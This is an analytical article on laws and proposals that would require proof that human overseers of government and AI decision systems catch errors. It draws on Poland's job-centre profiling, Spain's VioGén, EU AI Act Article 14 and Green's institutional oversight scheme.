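# Proposals to require evidence that human overseers can catch system errors

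## Human oversight and the question of whether it works

Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system, or reviews its outputs, and has the power to correct or stop it. Courts, police forces, welfare agencies and hospitals use software to score people or recommend decisions about them, and the rules that allow this often require a person, the overseer, to stay involved. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world that call for such oversight. Their drafters appealed to human rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that people can oversee these systems effectively.

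Poland's job centres show why that evidence matters. In 2014 the government gave its employment offices, in almost 350 towns and cities, a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, reports that the software used 24 data points. Eight, including age, gender and disability, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which a clerk matched each answer to a fixed list, such as 22 options for the person's main obstacle to finding work. About two thirds of people were placed in the second profile, which received the most resources, and around 30 per cent in the third, for which job centres had little to offer in practice. Clerks had the final say and could reject the computer's result.

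Early statistics showed refusals in just under 1 per cent of cases. Later research found a higher rate, but still below 4 per cent. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a refusal.

Nobody can say how many wrong profiles the clerks let through. A refusal rate of 1 per cent would fit software that was right 99 times in 100 and clerks who caught every mistake, but it would also fit clerks who hardly looked. Some clerks changed the answers they typed in to get the profile they wanted, and these changes were not counted as refusals. Poland also had no standard for judging whether a profile was wrong. Internal ministry papers show that officials tuned the formula to aim for fixed shares of the unemployed in each group (at first 20, 60 and 20 per cent) and did not try to estimate anyone's chances of finding work.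 *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, an analysis of the Polish algorithm by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, points out that restricted access to such systems often leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the underlying models were sound. The government withdrew the scheme in 2019 after the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified the data the scheme used, an objection unrelated to whether clerks caught errors.

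Spain has somewhat better records for VioGén, the software its police use to score the risk that a woman's partner will attack her again. In a New York Times investigation, published in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), officials said that officers accept about 95 per cent of the scores. Interior Ministry records show that about 8 per cent of women with a "negligible" score and 14 per cent with a "low" score reported further abuse. These figures give a rough idea of how often a reassuring score was too low, but not of how many wrong scores officers noticed and changed, or how many correct ones they made wrong.

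### What an overseer has to do

To correct an error, an overseer must see it, judge it to be an error, have the power to act, and act in time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as monitoring and intervening. They argue that a person can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to take it.

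Overseers' ability to catch errors depends on the information they have. The Polish software did not show clerks the formula behind a profile, so they could compare the result only with their own impression of the person. In Spain, police accepted a low risk score for Lobna Hemid in January 2022, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours told reporters that the police had never interviewed them, which would mean that officers accepted the score without the neighbours' evidence.

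Judging a system's output is difficult when the system is, on average, more accurate than the overseer. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, imagines a diagnostic tool that is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors who are right in 80 per cent. Suppose that the diagnosis is a plain yes or no, that a doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, and that she overrides the tool whenever she disagrees. In 100 cases the tool makes 10 errors, and she catches 8 of them. But she also rejects 18 of its 90 correct answers, so overall accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 80. Her detection rate (the share of the system's errors that she notices) is 80 per cent, yet her patients would have been diagnosed more accurately by the tool alone. To improve on the tool, she needs some way of telling which disagreements to trust.

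Overseers may have the power to act only on paper, or not at all. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, cites the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to standardise grades in 2020 in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The regulator's external advisory group could not alter how the algorithm worked. Other overseers have the authority but hesitate to use it because the system may turn out to have been right. Polish clerks had to give a reason only when they departed from the computer's advice, which made it easier to agree.

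The time overseers have to catch an error varies widely. A driver may have a second or two. A caseworker could in principle spend an afternoon on a file, but a heavy caseload shortens that to minutes.

An overseer corrects an error only if all four steps succeed. As an illustration, if each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the overseer would correct about 66 of every 100 errors, though real steps are not independent. An agency may therefore pay for training that improves staff judgment and see little change, because the obstacle was lack of time or fear of a supervisor.

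### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to overlook a problem it missed, despite evidence that the output is wrong. Agreement alone does not show automation bias, since a clerk who accepts a correct profile after reading the file has done the job properly.

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, the overseer acts on a wrong output. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In an error of omission, the system raises no alarm and the overseer does nothing, despite evidence of a problem. For example, a radiologist might miss a bleed on a head scan in a region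 that an AI tool failed to highlight. The distinction matters when collecting evidence, because a hospital that rechecks only the highlighted regions will not find bleeds in the unmarked ones.

Reliance may also build up with use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that systems that give people direct answers led them to rely on the system more over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors. This is a researcher's summary of his own work in an opinion article, so it deserves some caution. If the finding holds, testing new staff in their first week would overstate how well they will catch errors after longer use.

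Telling overseers to be more sceptical may not solve the problem, since people also reject correct advice. Failures of oversight also have causes outside the overseer's mind. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish caseworkers, identifies four sets of factors that shaped their oversight: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. A laboratory experiment can reproduce the technology fairly well, but it will struggle to reproduce a clerk's fear of a supervisor.

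### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing about the operators of industrial processes, explained why the overseer's job tends to be harder than the one automation replaced. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often has little support in doing them. The two general tasks that remain are to monitor whether the system is working correctly and, if it is not, to call someone more experienced or take over.

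To take over from an automated system, a person must understand the process and know its current state. That understanding comes from practice and feedback, and automation removes much of both. Learning the current state takes time, which may not be available in an emergency. So someone with little recent practice takes control when the situation is most unusual. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a practitioner's guide to Lisanne Bainbridge's paper, quotes her central point that once automation takes away the easy parts of a task, the difficult parts can become more difficult.

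Monitoring has a different weakness. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a later commentary on the paper, applies the finding to people expected to take the wheel of a self-driving car in an emergency. As a system becomes more reliable, an overseer who monitors it sees fewer errors and so finds it harder to stay attentive enough to catch them.

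Her case rests on operator psychology rather than measured failure rates, and it fits some jobs better than others. Her point about vigilance applies most directly to someone watching a continuous process, and less to a caseworker who is kept busy opening one file after another. Her point about skill applies to both, since a clerk who has spent years approving profiles may no longer be able to produce a good one unaided. In a more recent example from aviation, Boeing assumed that software on the 737 MAX could handle routine adjustments to the stabiliser while pilots managed anything unusual. The EDPS recounts that the software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and that pilots with little information and inadequate training hesitated or struggled to override it. The failure contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

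### Drivers as overseers

Partial automation has brought the same problem to ordinary roads. In what the industry calls a Level 2 car, the driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must keep watching the road. For long stretches the driver has nothing to correct, and then an error may come without warning. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.

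Automated driving is the most closely studied case of a person supervising a machine that is usually right, largely because evidence is easier to collect. A missed error can end in a collision, which the police record and safety agencies may investigate. Many cars log their speed and steering and whether the automation was on. A camera can track the driver's eyes, and researchers can stage a failure in a simulator or on a test track and time the response to a fraction of a second. When a job centre's system profiles someone wrongly, there is far less evidence, and a person who misses out on a training course as a result may never learn that a better decision was possible.

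Driving also simplifies the overseer's task, which limits what other fields can learn from it. Everyone would agree that a truck across the road is a hazard, and the driver always has the power to brake, so the task is mostly to see the problem and react in time. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about attention from driving, but less about a caseworker who has read the file carefully, suspects that the score is wrong, and doubts that her manager will back her.

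### Three kinds of legal duty

The simplest duty is to have a person present. Canada's rules for federal agencies, in the 2021 version that Green surveyed, required a human to make the final decision when an agency used a high-risk system. Poland's job centres would have met that requirement even if their staff had never rejected the system's output. Twenty of the 41 documents Green surveyed take the least demanding approach he found, restricting decisions made "solely" by automated means.

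Requiring only that a human be present may do some harm if that person catches few errors. In-Mind reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept an AI system, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks. Agencies can also use the human reviewer to justify less scrutiny. In the opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, says that the US Department of Homeland Security avoids classifying AI tools as high-risk by arguing that a human reviews their output. Human review also takes staff time, so an agency short of staff has good reason to ask what its reviewers achieve. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) attributes the view in the title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

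A more demanding duty is to give overseers suitable tools, training and authority. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act leans towards this by requiring that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. The duty answers a common complaint, made in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, that a reviewer can satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. Inspectors can check most of these conditions by reading documents and looking at the screen, but they learn only what the organisation provided, not whether overseers catch errors. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had professional training, and wrong suggestions still made them less accurate.

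The most demanding duty is an effectiveness-based one, under which an organisation complies only if it has evidence that its overseers catch errors. Their presence, training or tools alone are not enough. Green, for example, proposes that agencies produce empirical support for human oversight before they adopt an algorithm. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, which would extend the duty to the time when the system is in use.

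Such a duty covers only part of what people want from human oversight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they treat error detection as the middle of three levels. The lowest is a safe handover when the system reaches its limits, and the highest is a partnership that outperforms both the person and the machine. A human reviewer may also explain a decision, listen to an objection or take responsibility, and someone who catches few errors might still do these things well. But where a law relies on the overseer to stop wrong decisions, it is hard to avoid measuring the detection rate, which requires defining an error. Poland's ministry would have had to state what made a profile wrong before it could give clerks files with known errors and count how many they refused.

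## What current law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the obvious place to look for a legal duty to prove that overseers catch errors. It covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission assessment that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

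No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Inspectors and courts have therefore had no chance to show how strictly they will interpret the article, and lawyers can rely only on its wording, official guidance and draft standards.

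### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies or public bodies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. A provider could argue that a system meets this requirement if a careful, well-trained person could oversee it, even if the staff who actually do so perform poorly. An inspector could reply that nobody knows whether people can oversee a system effectively until some have tried. Paragraph 2 supports the inspector's reading because it defines the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an overseer who misses errors does little to reduce those risks.

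Under paragraph 3, the provider must either build safeguards into the system or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. The safeguards must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Testing overseers could be one of these measures, but the paragraph does not mention it.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate":

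- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it, including with a view to detecting and addressing anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- to remain aware of automation bias;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide, in any situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

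An inspector can check the override function and the stop button by trying them. It is harder to establish whether overseers understand the system and interpret its output correctly. The paragraph mentions detecting problems only once, as a purpose of monitoring, and sets no detection rate that overseers must meet. It also sets no minimum time for review, so a welfare office could give its staff all five abilities and then allow them two minutes per file.

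Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the Act's provision on awareness of automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. During drafting, the European Parliament cited experiments on over-reliance and called for training and safeguards to overcome it. The final text requires only that providers enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which a warning in the manual would satisfy. They argue that regulators should instead read it as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely.

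Their reading is sensible, but it would be hard to enforce without data on both missed errors and false alarms. A provider worried about liability might design prompts that encourage overseers to doubt the system. Overseers would then probably catch more errors, but they might also overturn more correct results, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that one decision is not enough to show that an overseer is biased, and that for many decisions nobody can say for certain what the right answer was.

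Article 14 also places most of the burden on the provider, which cannot see the workplace. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, staffing and how managers react to an override. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, note that the Act does not oblige providers and deployers to cooperate in designing oversight. They interpret a deployer's freedom to organise oversight as carrying an obligation to identify and test the overseers' tasks first, though this obligation is not in the Act's text. They find a firmer basis for evidence during use in Article 72, which requires providers to monitor systems after sale. Providers could use this monitoring to collect information from deployers on whether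 the oversight measures work.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include many of the most likely uses.

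The second person adds more if the two make different mistakes. If each officer would wrongly confirm 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 4 per cent. But two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph will often make the same mistake, and more often if the second knows what the first decided. The EDPS recommends parallel checks, in which neither person sees the other's decision, to limit that influence. Paragraph 5 requires separate verification but no evidence of how many false matches a pair of reviewers lets through.

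### What guidance and draft standards say about testing

The European Commission's guidance so far deals mostly with which systems count as high-risk, rather than how to oversee them (*Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI*, 2026). The Commission published three sets of draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) describes.

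Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot escape the high-risk rules by having a person review the output, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains. Oversight is a condition of complying with those rules. Further guidelines are due on risk management, quality management and the general requirements for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), but these are not guidelines on Article 14 itself.

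Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives more specific advice on testing. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. Before launch, the deployer turns this mode on, using data and cases like those expected in real use, and analyses how staff respond. In one example, a system for granting aid to families proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official must notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. In another, a doctor must catch an unsuitable insulin dose.

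This tests people and system together, and it comes close to what an effectiveness-based duty would require before use. However, the guide is not legally binding, and it does not specify how many errors to seed, what the pass mark is, or what happens to staff who miss them. It does not mention counting correct outputs that staff wrongly reject, so an official who marked every proposal as wrong would catch all the errors. Its suggested paperwork includes manuals that describe the forced error function, but not the results of using it. AESIA also restricts the function to test environments, because a deliberate error in live work could become a real one. A deployer could therefore use it to check staff before launch and during later training, but not to see how they handle real files when they are busy.

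Technical standards may matter more in practice. Once the Commission accepts a European standard for the AI Act and publishes its reference, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards body DIN, is the English version of prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight. Its public enquiry in Germany ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026.

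The draft has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", separate from the clause on awareness of it. Other headings cover matters that Article 14 leaves out, including the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is not technically possible. For biometric identification, the headings include mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other. But in the contents list that DIN published, the testing clause shares one page with the awareness clause and the start of the section on interpreting outputs, which leaves little room for a full protocol setting out whom to test, on how many cases, and what counts as a failure.

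To speed up the AI standards, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the final formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, and that any comments are left for the next version. If they use that route for this draft, a comment asking for a minimum number of test cases would not affect the edition that providers first rely on. A parallel international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), contains guidance rather than requirements.

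It is still undecided whether compliance tests will be light or demanding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that they will range from simple checklists to empirical tests of oversight in specific settings. A clause on testing for automation bias could lead to either a simple checklist or an empirical test.

### "Meaningful" involvement in other laws

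Article 22 of the GDPR gives people rights against decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so an organisation can use a human reviewer to avoid Article 22, though not the AI Act's high-risk rules.

Regulators have tried to stop organisations from relying on a reviewer who does nothing. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, oversight must be meaningful rather than a "token gesture", and should be carried out by someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". According to Corrêa and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice used the same reasoning in SCHUFA, a case about a German credit-scoring company, where it emphasised that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome. In an earlier case on airline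 passenger data, the court required member states to give the officials who review automated matches "clear and precise rules".

It is easier to prove that a reviewer influences outcomes than that she is good at catching errors. If she changed one decision in five at random, override records would prove her influence, but her changes would do more harm than good to a system that is usually right. Like the refusal rates in Poland, those records could not show whether she catches errors.

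Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act itself does not require any testing of the reviewer.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027, are more specific about what the reviewer does. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. The review requirement goes beyond the authority and competence in the European guidance. A business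 could try to prove that reviewers meet it by logging which files they open and for how long, but a reviewer can read the whole file and still defer to a wrong score.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, grades systems by their likely impact on people. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive also provides for staff training and for testing systems before launch, including for bias in their data, but it sets no minimum for the errors the person must catch.

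US federal guidance comes somewhat closer to requiring evidence that overseers can catch errors. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Agencies must also train and assess operators well enough that they can interpret the AI's output and act on it. An agency could meet the assessment requirement by planting errors in the output and measuring how many its staff catch. But the memorandum sets no measure of error detection, so a quiz at the end of an online course would probably also be enough.

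Several US states are also building human review into their rules for public-sector AI. Spatola lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among those strengthening their frameworks. He sees a gap that policymakers should fill by having agencies test whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system.

### The EDPS on checking whether oversight works

The EDPS paper of September 2025 calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. By these definitions, a clerk who has full authority but never improves a decision provides neither kind of oversight. The paper states that it offers no legal interpretation, so an organisation that doesn't meet its definitions has not necessarily broken any law.

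The European Data Protection Supervisor wants regular external audits that examine staff as well as software, including how far staff rely on the system's outputs, whether they have time to intervene and whether managers welcome challenges to those outputs. It treats the high rate at which officers agree with Spain's VioGén system as a reason to ask whether they still judge for themselves.

One of its suggestions is that, where there is no urgency, an operator record a decision before seeing the system's. This would help an auditor find out whether the system leads operators into error. Suppose that a police officer rates a case as high risk, then sees a low score from the system and lowers the rating. The two ratings show that the system changed the officer's mind. If later events or an expert review show that the first rating was right, the auditor has found an error that the officer first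 avoided and then accepted. Without the first rating, the auditor would see only that the officer and the system agreed.

The EDPS discusses checking a sample of decisions when a system makes too many for people to review them all. It notes that reviewers then find errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors outside the sample may never be corrected. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and covering different groups of people. An auditor who used only such a sample would get a distorted estimate of the overall error rate, because it would contain too many difficult cases. The auditor could solve this by also drawing a random sample or by correcting for the uneven sampling.

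The paper also proposes "awareness checkpoints", short tasks or simulated anomalies placed in the operator's normal work. They help keep operators alert and produce data on their attention over time. Its example is airport X-ray screening, where software inserts images of fictional threats among real bags. These checkpoints go further than AESIA's forced error mode, which is not used in live operation.

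The EDPS describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify using a system and share the results of empirical tests of how well its overseers perform. The EDPS also warns against scapegoating operators. If an operator misses a critical alert, it wants investigators to ask why the system produced so many alerts, or why the procedures gave so little help. Punishing staff for every missed test case would give them a reason to reject outputs they believed to be correct.

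### Tests with users in medical devices

None of these general rules on AI and automated decisions requires an organisation to test people and system together before use and show that the people catch errors. Article 14 could require this if the final standard or the courts give "effectively" a strict meaning. Makers of medical devices, however, have been testing their products with users for years, under rules that are an example of how the law can require such testing.

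The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors describes validation testing, in which people who represent a device's real users try the final design under realistic conditions, with the instructions and training that real users would get. The manufacturer recruits these participants from outside its own staff. It should include at least 15 from each distinct group of users, so a device for use by both nurses and patients at home would need at least 30.

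The test focuses on critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. For an infusion pump, setting the dose would be one, and responding to an alarm might be another. The manufacturer watches participants for mistakes and near misses, because asking them whether the screen was clear is not a substitute for watching them use it. It then interviews them about what went wrong.

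No percentage counts as a pass. After a failure, the manufacturer must work out the cause and how serious the harm could be. If the design contributed to a serious risk, the manufacturer is expected to change it and test the change with users again. If some risk remains, the manufacturer has to explain why it cannot reasonably reduce it further and why the device's benefits outweigh it. The international standard IEC 62366-1 similarly requires manufacturers to identify situations in which a mistake could lead to harm and to evaluate the finished interface in them. It does not set the number of participants.

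Fifteen people are enough to expose common design faults but too few to measure a failure rate precisely. If one user in ten would make a certain mistake, a group of 15 has about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one who does. But even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 18 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A welfare agency that wanted to know whether its staff catch 70 or 90 per cent of wrong decisions would need many more trials.

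The tests also check mainly for mistakes people make with a device, rather than mistakes the device makes. A nurse who sets the pump correctly has completed that task, even if she would never notice it delivering the wrong dose. A manufacturer could add a fault to the test and make noticing it a critical task, much as AESIA suggests with its insulin example. For a diagnostic tool, the manufacturer would show doctors scans that the software has misread, and enough correctly read scans to reveal whether the doctors had simply stopped trusting the software.

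## Proposals to make human oversight depend on proof

The medical device rules are based on the assumption that a manufacturer cannot know how people will use its product until it has watched them use it. Green wants governments to apply the same principle to the people who oversee their algorithms. His article makes the fullest case for requiring proof that overseers can do the job, and several later proposals build on it or dispute it.

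### What 41 policies ask of the human

Of the 41 documents in Green's survey, 23 were laws or bills and 8 were official guidance. The other 10 concerned risk assessment tools in the United States. Some of these tools predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and one helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate.

He sorted the documents by how much they ask of the human. Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, and twelve of these explicitly give people a right to have a person look at the decision afterwards. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, including Canada's directive and all ten on the American risk tools. Allegheny County, for instance, answers worries about its tool by saying that supervisors have "full discretion" over which calls to pursue. The remaining seven ask for "meaningful"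 human input. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh its output against all other relevant factors.

### Two objections to these policies

Green's main objection is that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. A restriction on solely automated decisions misses many of the controversial cases, because a person usually makes the final decision already in courts and child welfare agencies. Discretion to override an algorithm helps little if people use it badly, and he cites studies in which people rejected accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice. He is almost as doubtful about "meaningful" review, because explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

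He also cites a contrary study, in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. The research therefore gives good reason to doubt any untested oversight arrangement, but it does not show that oversight always fails.

Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and biases in COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, but it allowed judges to consult the scores in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. Judges have no reason to look at a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, but if it is allowed to, they have to catch its mistakes, and the court had little evidence that they would.

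Oversight also gives senior officials someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose the system.

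This second objection would apply even if overseers were excellent, because testing them cannot settle whether an agency should have the system at all. Critics of predictive policing, for example, object to what it does when it works as intended, and competent reviewers would only make it harder to oppose.

### Institutional oversight

Green's remedy, institutional oversight, would require an agency to publicly justify an algorithm and its human review before using the algorithm. The agency would write a report, and the public or a democratically accountable body would then approve or reject it.

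The report must explain why the algorithm should be used in the decision. Green would ban some uses. For the rest, whether to use an algorithm depends on how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests show that its predictions are accurate and fair, and if outsiders can examine its code, training data and development.

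| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, using the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, using the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

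Checking whether an applicant's income is below a fixed limit needs little discretion, so reliable software could decide most cases. Green allows for some human supervision there, but warns that too much could make the decisions worse. Deciding whether to take a child into care needs much more discretion, so even an accurate prediction could only inform a social worker. Real decisions will often fall between these examples, and he treats the table as a pair of sliding scales.

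Before a person and an algorithm work together, the agency would have to show that people can oversee the algorithm and that using it improves decisions. Showing that the algorithm is accurate when used alone would not be enough. Developers would first run experiments with laypeople in a laboratory or on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they can recruit many participants quickly. They could compare designs, such as one that asks people for their own judgment before showing them the algorithm's. They would then test the best designs with practitioners, such as judges or caseworkers, in a laboratory. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these results were favourable.

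The agency would keep monitoring after adoption because judges' use of algorithms can change over time and depends on how each office introduces them. To check for racial disparities, for example, it might track when judges override the algorithms.

Laboratory tests before adoption show the agency whether practitioners can catch errors, but not whether they will do so at work. A judge in a laboratory has no crowded court list and no fear of newspaper coverage if a released defendant attacks someone. Records of overrides will not show whether practitioners catch errors at work either, just as they did not in Poland.

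Green's local model for the approval stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts. A 2018 ordinance there requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the council to discuss it at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could adapt their procedure for making regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them. A council can judge whether the police should have a certain tool, which laboratory tests cannot determine. It may be less able to judge the test results, especially if the agency reports a high detection rate without the false alarm rate.

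### Would the burden of proof block useful systems?

Green wants policymakers to presume that human oversight is ineffective until an agency proves otherwise. The obvious objection is that this would keep useful systems out of service during testing, while the old process went on producing mistakes that no one has been required to measure. Suppose that caseworkers get 20 in 100 decisions wrong alone and 12 with a tool's help. In an office that makes 10,000 decisions a year, each year of delay would mean 800 avoidable mistakes. The rule is also lopsided because it requires evidence for the new arrangement but none for the caseworkers it would assist.

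Green's scheme limits the burden of proving that human oversight works. It applies only to decisions above some threshold of stakes, and a trustworthy algorithm can handle low-discretion decisions without proof that a human would catch its errors. The scheme's early experiments, which use laypeople, are quick. Green also notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform the process in other ways.

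These concessions help least where a tool looks promising and discretion matters, as in child protection. By default, Green would have people there keep deciding without the tool. He does not say where the high-stakes threshold lies or how strong the proof must be. A small agency may have too few staff for a convincing experiment. It could use results from elsewhere, but Green cites evidence that practitioners respond differently depending on local details. An agency that wants to avoid the tests has an incentive to describe its decisions as needing little discretion.

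Adopting a tool too early also does harm, which may last longer than a delay. If the tool instead raised the error rate from 20 to 25 per cent, the same office would make 500 extra mistakes a year, possibly without noticing.

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the agency is that it and its vendor have the software, cases and staff to run a test far more easily than anyone else. That argument holds even if human overseers perform better in later research than in the studies Green relies on. The presumption is hardest to defend when the existing process is plainly poor. A short trial on a random share of cases would then produce evidence under real working conditions and deliver some of any benefit. Such a trial could fit into Green's sequence between laboratory testing and full adoption, though he does not propose one.

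### Comparing outcomes with and without the human

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, made a similar demand while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. It called for Article 14 to acknowledge that human oversight is not always reliable, and for mandatory tests of that oversight for every high-risk use. The tests would be part of the conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements.

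The proposed tests would establish whether people can judge the quality of the system's advice and overrule it when necessary. In the simplest version, the tester compares outcomes under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. This identifies overseers who make outcomes worse by rejecting correct outputs. The doctor in In-Mind's example, whose overrides did more harm than good, would fail this test.

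Michigan's unemployment agency offers a crude real-life version of the comparison. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the agency's software, MiDAS, accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers seem to have helped, although they may have seen a different mix of cases. But an error rate of 44 per cent is still far too high, and a system with that rate would pass a test that only required human reviewers to improve on the software.

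Green instead compares the person and the algorithm together with the person alone, to test whether the algorithm improves human decisions. Suppose the person alone is right in 80 cases out of 100, the algorithm alone in 90, and the two together in 85. This arrangement meets Green's requirement but fails Walter's comparison, because the algorithm does better without the person. An agency needs all three figures to know whether to change the person's role, the algorithm's, or neither.

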